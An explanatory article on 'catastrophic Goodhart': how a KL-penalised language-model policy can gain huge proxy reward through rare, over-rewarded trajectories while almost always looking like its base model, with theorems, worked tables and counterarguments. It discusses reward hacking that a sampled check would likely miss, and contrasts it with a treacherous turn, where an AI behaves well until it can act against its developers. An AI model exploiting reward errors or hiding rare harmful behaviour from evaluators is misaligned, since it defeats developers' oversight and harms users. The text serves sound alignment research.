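# How a KL-regularised policy can hide rare high-reward trajectories behind ordinary behaviour

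## Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A KL-regularised policy is an AI system, today most often a language model, that developers train to earn a high reward, with a penalty for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers add it because the reward is always somewhat wrong, and a system that keeps to familiar behaviour should have fewer chances to exploit the errors.

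Because KL divergence is an average over what the trained system does, a system can almost always copy its earlier version, very occasionally take a wildly over-rewarded course of action, and still incur almost no KL penalty. Suppose that ordinary behaviour earns a reward of about 0, and that the trained system behaves exactly like its earlier version 9,999 times in 10,000. The other time, it does something that earns a reward of 200,000. The average reward is then about 20, but a person who reads a hundred outputs has only about a 1% chance of seeing the rare behaviour. Researchers dispute whether real training would produce such a system, and how easily an observer could detect it.

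### Policies, trajectories and proxy rewards

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete sequence of actions. For a language model, this is one full response to a prompt or one whole episode of work with tools. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as a single action. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, with the text so far as the situation. The base policy, π₀, is the model from which developers measure departures, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The trained policy, π, is the model that training produces.

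In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that developers fit to human judgements. In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained the policy to score well on it. Such comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary and we can set it at the base policy's average reward.

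The fitted score is a proxy for what people want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which set out the gap described above, writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward error. The trajectory that scores 200,000 may have a true utility of 0, in which case its entire score is error. Goodhart's law is the general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording. An error that occurs once in a billion of the base policy's responses does no harm until someone optimises the proxy reward.

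### What the KL divergence charges for

The divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) · log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)],

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Each trajectory contributes the log of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by how often the *trained* policy takes it.

A case with two outcomes shows what this weighting does. Let the base policy take one extreme trajectory with probability q and the trained policy take it with probability p, and let the trained policy keep all other trajectories in their old proportions. The sum then collapses to two terms:

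KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If p is 1/10,000, as in the opening example, and q is one in a billion, the trained policy makes the extreme trajectory 100,000 times as likely, and the log of that ratio is 11.5. For every other trajectory, the ratio is slightly below 1 and its log is about −0.0001. Weighted by how often the trained policy produces each kind of trajectory, these logs contribute 0.00115 and −0.0001, for a total of about 0.00105 nats. When p is small but far larger than q, Kwa and colleagues approximate the total by p · log(p/q), which is about a tenth too high here.

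The divergence grows only logarithmically with the trajectory's rarity under the base policy. If the base policy took the trajectory once in 10¹⁰⁰ responses instead of once in a billion, the divergence would rise to just 0.022 nats. If the regularised policy took extreme trajectories twice as often, the divergence would roughly double. The size of the reward has no effect, so a trajectory adds the same number of nats whether it scores 200 or 200,000. The rest of the discussion of extreme rewards depends on this.

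KL divergence is also asymmetric, so KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π) generally differ. If the trained policy does something to which the base policy gives probability zero, KL(π‖π₀) is infinite. If it stops doing something that the base policy does, the missing trajectories contribute nothing, and the divergence rises only because everything else becomes slightly more probable. Dropping 1% of the base policy's behaviour gives a divergence of 0.01 nats, while moving 1% of the probability onto a trajectory that the base policy takes once in a billion gives 0.15 nats. Omission produces a large divergence only when the policy drops much of the base policy's behaviour. Dropping half of it gives 0.69 nats.

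Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that the KL term penalises a policy for placing probability where the reference would not. The penalty is infinite where the reference gives zero probability, but this seldom happens because language models ordinarily give every token at least a tiny probability. The penalty is 11.5 nats when the extreme trajectory occurs, but that happens only once in 10,000 trajectories, so it adds little to the average.

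Software does not always implement the formula correctly. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) examined the common practice of estimating the divergence from samples and differentiating the estimate. For the simplest estimate, the gradient averages to zero, so there is no penalty. For a popular lower-variance estimate, the gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀‖π). Tang and Munos warn that several open-source projects may have these faults. The reversal matters for rare extremes. In the two-outcome example, KL(π₀‖π) is only 0.0001 nats, a tenth of the correct figure, and it stays there however improbable the trajectory is under the base policy.

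### From single actions to whole trajectories

A language model produces a response token by token, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum. Tang and Munos give the result for a response y of T tokens:

KL(π‖π₀) = E [ Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ],

with t running from 1 to T and the expectation taken over responses that the trained policy writes. In words, the divergence of the whole trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each action. The short proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) splits the log-ratio of the response into one log-ratio per token, then observes that the term for a given token depends only on the text up to that token, so that everything later averages out.

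Because of this chain rule, a reported per-token divergence can look negligible even when the divergence over a whole response is large. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. A policy that always does what the base policy does with probability q has a divergence of log(1/q), so 10 nats is enough for a policy to give only responses of a kind the base policy produces once in 22,000 attempts.

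Kwa and colleagues define their penalty as the average divergence per action. Every trajectory has at least one action, so the average cannot exceed the sum. A trained policy with a tiny divergence over whole trajectories therefore has a tiny average too, but over a long response a tiny average can add up to a large divergence. Unless otherwise stated, figures in nats below refer to whole trajectories.

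### Penalty, cap and adjusted coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL term for two main reasons: to keep the output varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the KL term also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeats the first two reasons. For Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose is to limit the damage from reward errors, which is the purpose relevant here. A policy with a small divergence mostly writes text of a sort that the reward model saw in training, so this reasoning holds for typical outputs. It offers much less assurance about any single output.

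Developers can impose the restraint in three ways. A fixed penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that training maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the expectation is over the trained policy's trajectories and the coefficient β is a price per nat. (When this objective has an exact optimum, it is the exponential tilt, the base distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(U/β).) At β = 0.05, the fixed value that Lambert finds in the current code of the open-source project Open Instruct, the policy in the opening example would pay about 0.00005 for a gain of 20.

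A KL cap allows any policy whose divergence from the base policy stays within a fixed limit and forbids the rest. Divergence within the limit isn't penalised, so a policy under the cap gains nothing by moving closer to the base policy.

The third way is to adjust β during training until the divergence settles near a target. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clips it to the range −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result, so β changes by at most 2% per update. In one set of runs, the target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

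Such a controller can lower the coefficient β as well as raise it. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, β falls when the divergence is below the target, which lets the model stray further. If a policy stayed at 0.001 nats with a target of 8, β would shrink by 2% at every update, to about 13% of its starting value after a hundred updates. An adjusted coefficient therefore acts much like a cap on divergence that training tends to reach, whereas under a fixed penalty a policy can settle at a very small divergence.

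Later practice moved away from the controller. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports a sweep over fixed KL coefficients in which human raters scored the models poorly at both 0 and 2, and the best results came at around 0.01 to 0.02. According to Lambert, developers now mostly use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning and tool use, no KL term, as with the GLM-5 and Kimi models. Many of these recipes take their reward from an automatic check of the answer, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model. The weakness of the KL penalty is therefore a problem for only part of current training, since the rest has no KL penalty to discourage rare extreme trajectories.

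### Heavy and light tails

The two-outcome example assumed that the base policy takes the extreme trajectory once in a billion times. In a real case, the tail of the proxy reward determines this frequency, meaning how fast the probability of a score above x falls as x grows when the *base* policy chooses the trajectories.

A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(U > x) must go to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Any other tail is light. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, the normal by a wide margin. For the exponential distribution with P(U > x) = e^(−x), the product shrinks to zero for any t below 1. The Pareto distribution, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call the most celebrated of the heavy-tailed family, falls only as a power of x. With exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, P(U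 > x) = 1/x², so the product goes to infinity for every t > 0.

To see how the difference affects the KL penalty, suppose the trained policy raises the probability of a score above 200,000 to one in 10,000 and otherwise copies the base policy. This adds about 20 or more to the average reward under each distribution. The last column gives the KL divergence, calculated with the two-outcome formula.

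| Proxy reward under the base policy | P(U > 10) | P(U > 20) | Tail | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light | about 2,000,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | light | about 20 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | heavy | about 0.0014 |

The trained policy does the same thing in every row, but its KL divergence from the base policy differs. The divergence is about one nat per unit of average reward under the exponential and vastly larger under the normal. Under the Pareto it is close to zero, because the base policy already exceeds 200,000 once in 40 billion trajectories, and the natural logarithm of 40 billion is only about 24. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small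 divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) traces this to the same feature of the penalty, which is an average under the trained policy and need not grow in proportion to rare shifts in the tail.

A language model with a limited context length cannot have a strictly heavy-tailed reward, because it can write only finitely many responses and one of them must have the highest score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Whether a reward meets this looser definition depends on how high the scores go and how improbable the high-scoring responses are under the base policy, both of which have to be measured.

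## The argument that a KL penalty cannot stop rare extreme trajectories

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso first made this argument in a May 2024 forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, and Kwa and colleagues presented the full paper at NeurIPS that December. They claim that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, no KL penalty or cap can bound the average proxy reward, and a policy with an enormous average proxy reward may be no more useful than the base policy. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

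The argument rests on a general fact about probability distributions. Later steps extend it to policies and derive the effect on true utility.

### Raising the average at almost no cost

The argument starts with the distribution of proxy reward under the base policy, shifted to have mean zero. The base policy scores above a high threshold t with probability q. A new distribution raises that probability from q to p = c/t, where c is any positive constant, and scales down the probability of scores at or below t to compensate. The relative probabilities of scores above t stay the same, as do those of scores at or below t. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that as t grows, the gain in the mean is at least c in the limit, while the KL divergence from the original distribution goes to zero.

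The gain in the mean is

(p − q) · (average score above t − average score at or below t).

Scores above t average more than t. Since the overall mean is zero, the remaining scores average less than zero, so the difference in the second bracket exceeds t. The gain therefore exceeds (c/t − q) · t, which is c − tq. Scores above t contribute at least tq to the base policy's mean, and if that mean is finite, their contribution must shrink to zero as t grows. So tq also goes to zero, and in the limit the gain is at least c.

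The two-outcome formula given earlier gives the divergence exactly, because the ratio between new and old probabilities takes only two values, one above the threshold and one below. As t grows, p and q both go to zero, so the formula's second term, which covers scores at or below t, also goes to zero. The first term, p · log(p/q), is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). By the definition of a heavy tail, q exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) is less than at, so the first term is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

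The new distribution produces extreme scores with a frequency proportional to 1/t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the frequency multiplied by log(1/q) shrinks as t grows. The reward from each extreme score grows in proportion to t, which exactly offsets the lower frequency.

The constant c can be as large as we like. Setting it to a million gives an average reward of a million, and a large enough t brings the divergence below whatever limit applies. The average reward can also grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) by raising the probability of a score above t to 1/t^0.8, which falls slightly more slowly than c/t as t grows.

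### A worked example

The table shows the construction at three thresholds, with c = 10 and the Pareto reward from the earlier comparison of tails. That reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² and has a mean of 2.

| Threshold t | Frequency above t, base policy (q) | Frequency above t, trained policy (p) | Average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | about 22 | 0.082 |
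| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | about 22 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | about 22 | 0.000017 |

The average reward rises by 20 rather than 10 because scores above t average 2t in this distribution, while the proof uses only their lower bound, t. The policy in the middle row is the kind described at the start, with one trajectory in 10,000 earning about 200,000 on average.

Further down the table, the trained policy is closer to the base policy and its penalty is smaller, but its gain is the same. A larger penalty coefficient β can rule out policies near the top of the table, but not those far enough down. At β = 1,000, the policy in the first row would have a penalty of 82 for a gain of 20, so training would not favour it. For the same gain, the penalty would be about 1.3 in the middle row and less than 0.02 in the last. As β rises, the policies whose gain still exceeds their penalty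 are those that rely on rarer and more extreme trajectories.

With a light tail, rare extreme trajectories can no longer raise the average reward with little divergence. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), the same construction with c = 10 and t = 1,000 still raises the average by about 10, but the divergence is about 9.9 nats. Raising the threshold to 100,000 increases the divergence to 10.0 nats. Lowering it to 20 reduces the divergence to 9.3 nats, but then half of all trajectories score above 20. The exponential tilt, which stretches the whole distribution to a mean of 11, has the smallest divergence, at 7.6 nats. So while a heavy tail lets a policy gain reward with the least divergence by changing its behaviour very rarely, an exponential tail favours changes across the board, which people would notice.

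The extreme scores needn't be common under the base policy. Suppose the probability of scoring above t is e^(−√t), a tail that is lighter than any Pareto tail but still heavy. The base policy then scores above a million about once in 10⁴³⁴ trajectories. Raising that rate to one in 100,000 lifts the average score by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0099 nats. The divergence is small because it depends on the natural logarithm of 10⁴³⁴, which is about 1,000, while the gain in the average depends on the score of a million.

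*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives a related example with the same family of tails. A procedure draws n samples. With a small probability, c/log n, it returns the highest of them, and otherwise it returns one at random. The mutual information between the samples and the choice (a KL divergence that measures how much the choice depends on the samples) stays bounded as n grows. Yet the average value of the chosen sample grows without limit, and for the tail e^(−√t) it grows in proportion to log n or faster. Here too, the growth comes from the rare cases in which the procedure returns the highest sample.

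### Why the penalised objective has no optimum

A much older result from finance supports the same conclusion with a different argument. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (Dey and Juneja, 2012) examines how to adjust a model of asset prices to fit an analyst's view, such as a higher mean return, while keeping the KL divergence from the original model as small as possible. When prices are light-tailed, the solution is normally an exponential tilt, which reweights each outcome x by e^(λx). When the variable is Pareto-distributed and the analyst wants a higher mean, no such tilt exists, because the total weight is infinite for every positive λ.

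Dey and Juneja cut the distribution off at a maximum M, tilted what was left until it had the desired higher mean, and let M grow. The strength of the tilt and the KL divergence both went to zero. There is no closest model with that mean, because a larger M always gives a closer one. They thought such models didn't represent most applications and proposed a different measure of closeness.

The KL-penalised objective in reinforcement learning fails for the same reason. The best policy is the exponential tilt of the base policy when the reward is light-tailed and β is large enough. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilt does not exist for any β and E[U] − β · KL has no maximum, so the objective does not determine where training stops. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the policies in their proof as one family of high-performing policies and do not claim that optimisation must lead to them.

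### From rewards to policies

Theorem 1 is about reshaping a distribution of scores, but a policy can choose only actions, so it isn't obvious that a policy could produce the new distribution at such a low divergence. Theorem 3 shows that one can, under two conditions on the environment.

The transitions must be deterministic, so that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. This holds for a language model that writes one response, because each next state is the existing text plus the new token. The total reward must also depend only on the final state, which holds because the reward model scores only the finished text.

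The construction starts from the base policy's distribution over whole trajectories and multiplies each trajectory's probability by (c/t)/q if it scores above t, and by (1 − c/t)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two trajectory distributions equals the divergence between the two score distributions plus the average divergence among trajectories with equal scores. The second term is zero because trajectories with the same score keep their relative frequencies. The divergence between the trajectory distributions is therefore no larger than the divergence between the score distributions in Theorem 1.

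The next step is to derive a policy from the new distribution over trajectories. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as trajectories from that distribution do when they pass through the state. Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the response's probability under the new distribution. The bound on whole trajectories then implies a bound on the per-action average that Kwa and colleagues use as their penalty.

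Suppose the base policy writes a particular extreme response once in 10 billion attempts, and the trained policy writes it once in 10,000. Many ordinary responses begin with the same few words. If the base policy writes that opening once in 100 responses, the trained policy continues from it to the extreme response about 1% of the time. As the text becomes more peculiar, fewer ordinary responses share it. Once the text is so peculiar that the base policy writes it only once in a million responses, the trained policy continues to the extreme response about 99% of the time. The trained policy therefore looks ordinary at the start of nearly every response, and its token probabilities differ greatly from the base policy's only after text that the base policy hardly ever writes.

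The conditions matter more for agents that use tools or act in the world. Suppose an agent's extreme rewards come from winning a lottery. The base policy's reward may well be heavy-tailed, but the agent cannot choose to win. It can buy more tickets, but that changes its ordinary behaviour and increases the penalty accordingly. Theorem 1 would still give a distribution of rewards with a high mean and a low divergence, but no policy could produce it. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* leaves random environments to later work. Prompts pose a smaller problem of the same kind, since the policy does not choose them. The construction applies separately to each prompt for which the reward is heavy-tailed.

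### Why true utility hardly moves

A high proxy reward U would be welcome if the extreme trajectories were as good as their scores. Kwa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the true utility V is light-tailed under the base policy, so the base policy has a negligible chance of doing something extremely useful. If U is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the reward error X must be heavy-tailed, because U is the sum of V and X, and the sum of two light-tailed quantities is light-tailed.

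Their Theorem 2 is the mirror image of Theorem 1. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded increase in its mean, and the largest possible increase goes to zero with the divergence. They prove it by showing that the exponential tilt is the cheapest way to raise the mean, and that under a light tail the tilted mean is finite. One can also get there from a standard identity, which Dey and Juneja state in their finance paper. It implies that for every λ > 0,

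λ · E[V] under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E[e^(λV)] under π₀.

If V is light-tailed, the last term is finite for small λ, so the inequality bounds the utility of every policy with a given divergence. If V is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite for every λ and the inequality gives no bound.

For a normally distributed V with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the last term is λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the bound tightest gives

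E[V] under π ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* cites Russo and Zou's bound, which has the same form, for the average of a sample selected from light-tailed data. At the divergences in the Pareto table, utility can rise by at most 0.41σ in the first row, 0.05σ in the middle row and 0.006σ in the last.

These limits apply to any policy with those divergences. The policies in the table stay far below most of them because they differ so little from the base policy. In the middle row, the extreme trajectories make up one ten-billionth of the base policy's behaviour. Even if they were the best ten-billionth by true utility, they would average only about 6.5σ, and taking them once in 10,000 times would raise average utility by less than 0.001σ. If they were the worst ten-billionth, average utility would fall by the same amount.

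Kwa and colleagues combine Theorems 2 and 3 in Corollary 1. If utility is light-tailed, errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, and the KL divergence approaches zero, then the average proxy reward can go to infinity while average utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. This result holds regardless of how error and utility are related. The KL divergence must be measured over whole trajectories rather than averaged per action, and the construction in Theorem 3 meets this stricter requirement.

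"Catastrophic" is therefore a strong word for what the corollary establishes. The proxy reward rises sharply, but users get roughly what the base policy would have given them. If V has a normal distribution, or any other distribution with two light tails, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy cannot do much harm on average.

Large harm requires a heavy *lower* tail. The corollary allows one, because the definition of a light tail used here concerns only high values. Suppose the trajectory that scores 200,000 also has a true utility of −200,000, so that its reward error is 400,000. A policy that takes it once in 10,000 times has an average proxy reward of 20 and an average true utility of −20, and its divergence is as small as before. Applying Theorem 1 to −V instead of U shows that such policies exist whenever the losses are heavy-tailed. For a system that can do irreversible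 damage, this seems more serious than wasted training.

In the discussion below the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader asked what happens if utility and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that "KL divergence basically does not restrict the expected value of anything heavy-tailed", so average utility could end up anywhere. Kwa expected error to have the heavier tail, partly because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high values, and thought that utility would then depend mostly on how good the most over-rewarded outcomes happened to be. Kwa doubted that an outcome overestimated by 10 trillion points would be good. The reader thought the two tails might be about equally heavy, in which case one can predict almost nothing. Kwa allowed that errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model is as capable as the policy and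 developers keep updating it with new data.

The corollary also leaves open what happens at divergences well above zero. With a cap of 8 nats, a policy could take extreme trajectories using only 0.0013 nats and have almost all the rest left to become more useful, by up to 4σ if V is normal. Kwa and colleagues think utility would probably stay near the base level anyway. They sketch a plausible argument, though not a proof, about the incentives of a system that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits are less probable under the base policy, so at a fixed divergence the system has to reduce either frequency or quality to reach them. When most of the reward already comes from exploits, reducing quality lowers the reward very little, while reducing frequency lowers it a lot.

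A stronger result holds for one objective. Suppose that training maximises a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL divergence. Beyond some point, extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, and the only way left to improve it is to reduce the divergence. Every near-optimal policy therefore has a divergence close to zero and, by Theorem 2, gains almost no utility. If developers apply the bounded function to each trajectory's reward instead of to the average over all trajectories, they remove the heavy tail and the argument no longer applies.

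### Selecting for high reward without a KL penalty

To test whether the problem is specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues examine a different model of optimisation, which samples trajectories at random from the base policy and keeps only those that score above a threshold t. They show in Theorem 5 that, under certain conditions, the average utility of the kept trajectories approaches the base policy's average as t rises.

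The conditions are stricter than before. Error and utility must be statistically independent, and utility must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The error must also be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent samples is enormous, one of them is almost certainly enormous, rather than both being fairly large. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that none of them shifts the average much. Intuitively, a trajectory with an enormous score almost certainly has an enormous error, and because error and utility are independent, knowing the error gives no information about the utility.

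Suppose that V is standard normal and X has the Pareto tail 1/x². Among trajectories that score above 100, the average utility is only about 0.02. If X were standard normal too, error and utility would share the credit equally and the average utility would be about 50. (With light-tailed, independent errors, Theorem 4 gives a similarly favourable result for the KL penalty.)

Kwa and colleagues also simulated selection by drawing N samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward, for N up to 65,536. Where the error had a finite standard deviation, they made utility's twice as large, so that at first most of the variation in proxy reward came from utility. With normal errors, utility kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student t-distributed errors, utility generally rose at first and then fell. In five of six cases, the fall began at an N of around 100 or 1,000. With Lévy-distributed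 errors, which have an even heavier tail, utility never rose much above zero. In most of these cases, a developer who tested only mild selection would have seen the proxy working well.

The policy in Theorem 5 would be easy to notice. Every trajectory it takes has an extreme score, and its divergence from the base policy grows as the threshold rises, reaching about 9 nats at t = 100 in the Pareto example. The theorem therefore supports the claim that heavy-tailed error defeats optimisation in general, but adds little to the claim that the result can pass for ordinary behaviour. It also depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Kwa called "pretty unrealistic" in the forum discussion. If the largest errors fall on especially bad trajectories, strict selection would leave the system worse than the base policy.

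### The contrast with a treacherous turn

In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa and co-authors distinguish their result from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system with goals of its own behaves well until it has a good chance of acting against its developers successfully. The two may sound similar because the policy in their result almost always behaves normally and very occasionally does something extreme. A treacherous turn, however, requires a system that has goals other than those it was trained for and understands its situation well enough to choose when to act. The theorems assume neither, and the policy can be a plain table of probabilities with no representation of the reward, the penalty or the people watching.

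The extreme behaviour also differs from a planned coup in what determines its frequency. In the theorems, the frequency comes from the trade-off between reward and divergence and does not depend on the chance of being caught or stopped. A system planning a coup would act when it expected to succeed, which might be never or at the first opportunity. The policy in the middle row of the table takes an extreme trajectory once in 10,000 times, whether or not anyone is watching. An evaluator who runs it under ordinary conditions will therefore see the behaviour at that rate, whereas a system planning a treacherous turn could behave well in every trial that it recognised as a test.

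## The argument that the penalty is enough, and what reward tails look like

Theorem 1 applies only to heavy-tailed rewards. When the reward is bounded, or its tail falls fast enough, the penalised objective has a single best policy with several properties a developer would want. The case for the KL penalty rests on those properties and on measurements suggesting that the reward models in use have light tails.

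### The exponential tilt and its value

Let Z = E[exp(U/β)], with the expectation over the base policy's trajectories. If Z is finite, the exponential tilt is the policy

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(U(τ)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(τ) = β · log[π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β · log Z. If we substitute this for U in the penalised objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

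The first term on the right does not depend on the trained policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So the tilt is the only optimum, and the best attainable value is β · log E[exp(U/β)]. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof and notes that the result was already known in work that treats control as inference.

Whether the value is finite depends on the tail of the reward:

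| Reward under the base policy | Best value | At β = 2 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail (1 or 0), 10% pass | β · log(0.9 + 0.1 · e^(1/β)) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Standard normal | 1/(2β) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | β · log[β/(β − 1)], for β > 1 only | 1.39 | infinite |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A bounded reward gives a finite value, no higher than the maximum reward. A heavy-tailed reward gives an infinite value at every β, which matches the earlier result that the penalised objective has no maximum in this case.

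A real language model has finitely many responses, so Z is always finite, but one response can dominate it. Suppose again that ordinary trajectories score 0, and that the base policy takes one trajectory scoring 200,000 once in a billion times. The tilt multiplies the odds of that trajectory by exp(200,000/β). For the trained policy to take it once in 10,000 times, β would have to be about 17,400. At β = 9,650, the trajectory would make up half of the policy's behaviour, and at 5,000 the policy would do almost nothing else. At 0.05, a developer would see it in the first output. The exact optimum for a bounded reward can therefore fail badly, but the failure is both present and rare enough to miss only within a narrow range of β.

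### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilt as a Bayesian posterior. The base policy is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. By the identity above, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from this posterior. This is variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to sample from.

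On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is exactly right. Without it, the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A penalised policy keeps the variety of the base model while shifting towards better responses. The simplest case is a binary preference, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never swear. The posterior removes every response with a swear word and keeps the others in their original proportions.

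On the same reading, the developer can specify the wrong posterior, or training can fail to reach the right one. A rare trajectory with a mistaken score is a failure of specification, and Bayesian updating does not correct it, because the update treats the reward as correct. At β = 0.05, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A Bayesian would need to trust the reward model a great deal to update that much. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can learn to exploit inputs that fool the reward model.

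They also note that their account did not explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A normally distributed reward would produce this pattern, because the tilt then attains the earlier bound of σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. This is weak evidence that rewards in those experiments had light tails, since a policy in training need not pass through the exact optimum for each successive β.

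In practice, the penalty may have little advantage over early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments in which an explicit KL penalty achieved more proxy reward than early stopping at a given divergence, but no more true reward.

### The penalty as protection against an adversary

A different reading speaks directly to reward errors. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an opponent who knows the policy and subtracts an amount Δ(τ) from the reward of each trajectory. In the notation used here, and treating a whole response as one action, the opponent may choose any Δ that satisfies

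E[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 under the base policy.

The lowest average reward that the opponent can force on a policy is exactly E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀). Maximising the penalised objective therefore maximises this worst case, and the policy earns at least that much on average under every reward change the constraint allows.

The constraint makes the opponent offset reward reductions in some places with increases in others. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, where an agent gains 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Beside the pill, the opponent's best strategy lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A larger penalty protects the agent against larger changes but guarantees a lower value.

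This protection is small for rare, extreme rewards. Against a given policy, the opponent does the most damage by subtracting Δ(τ) = β · log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] from each trajectory's reward. If β = 0.05 and the policy takes the 200,000-point trajectory once in 10,000 times, the opponent subtracts 0.58 points from that trajectory. Even an opponent who raised every other reward without limit could subtract no more than β · log(1/q), or about 1.04 points. The guarantee therefore covers only about five millionths of the error if the entire score is error.

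For less extreme errors, the guarantee is stronger than it looks. Let Δ be the reward error X minus the constant β · log E[exp(X/β)], which makes the constraint hold exactly. The result is a lower bound on true utility:

E[V] under π ≥ E[U] under π − β · KL(π‖π₀) − β · log E[exp(X/β)] under π₀.

Suppose that the proxy reward U and its error X are both normal with mean zero, with standard deviations σ_U and σ_X under the base policy. For the tilt, the right-hand side is then (σ_U² − σ_X²)/(2β), so true utility improves whenever the proxy reward varies more than its error, however error and utility are related. This is substantial support for the penalty, but the guarantee fails when the error is heavy-tailed, because the last term is then infinite at every β.

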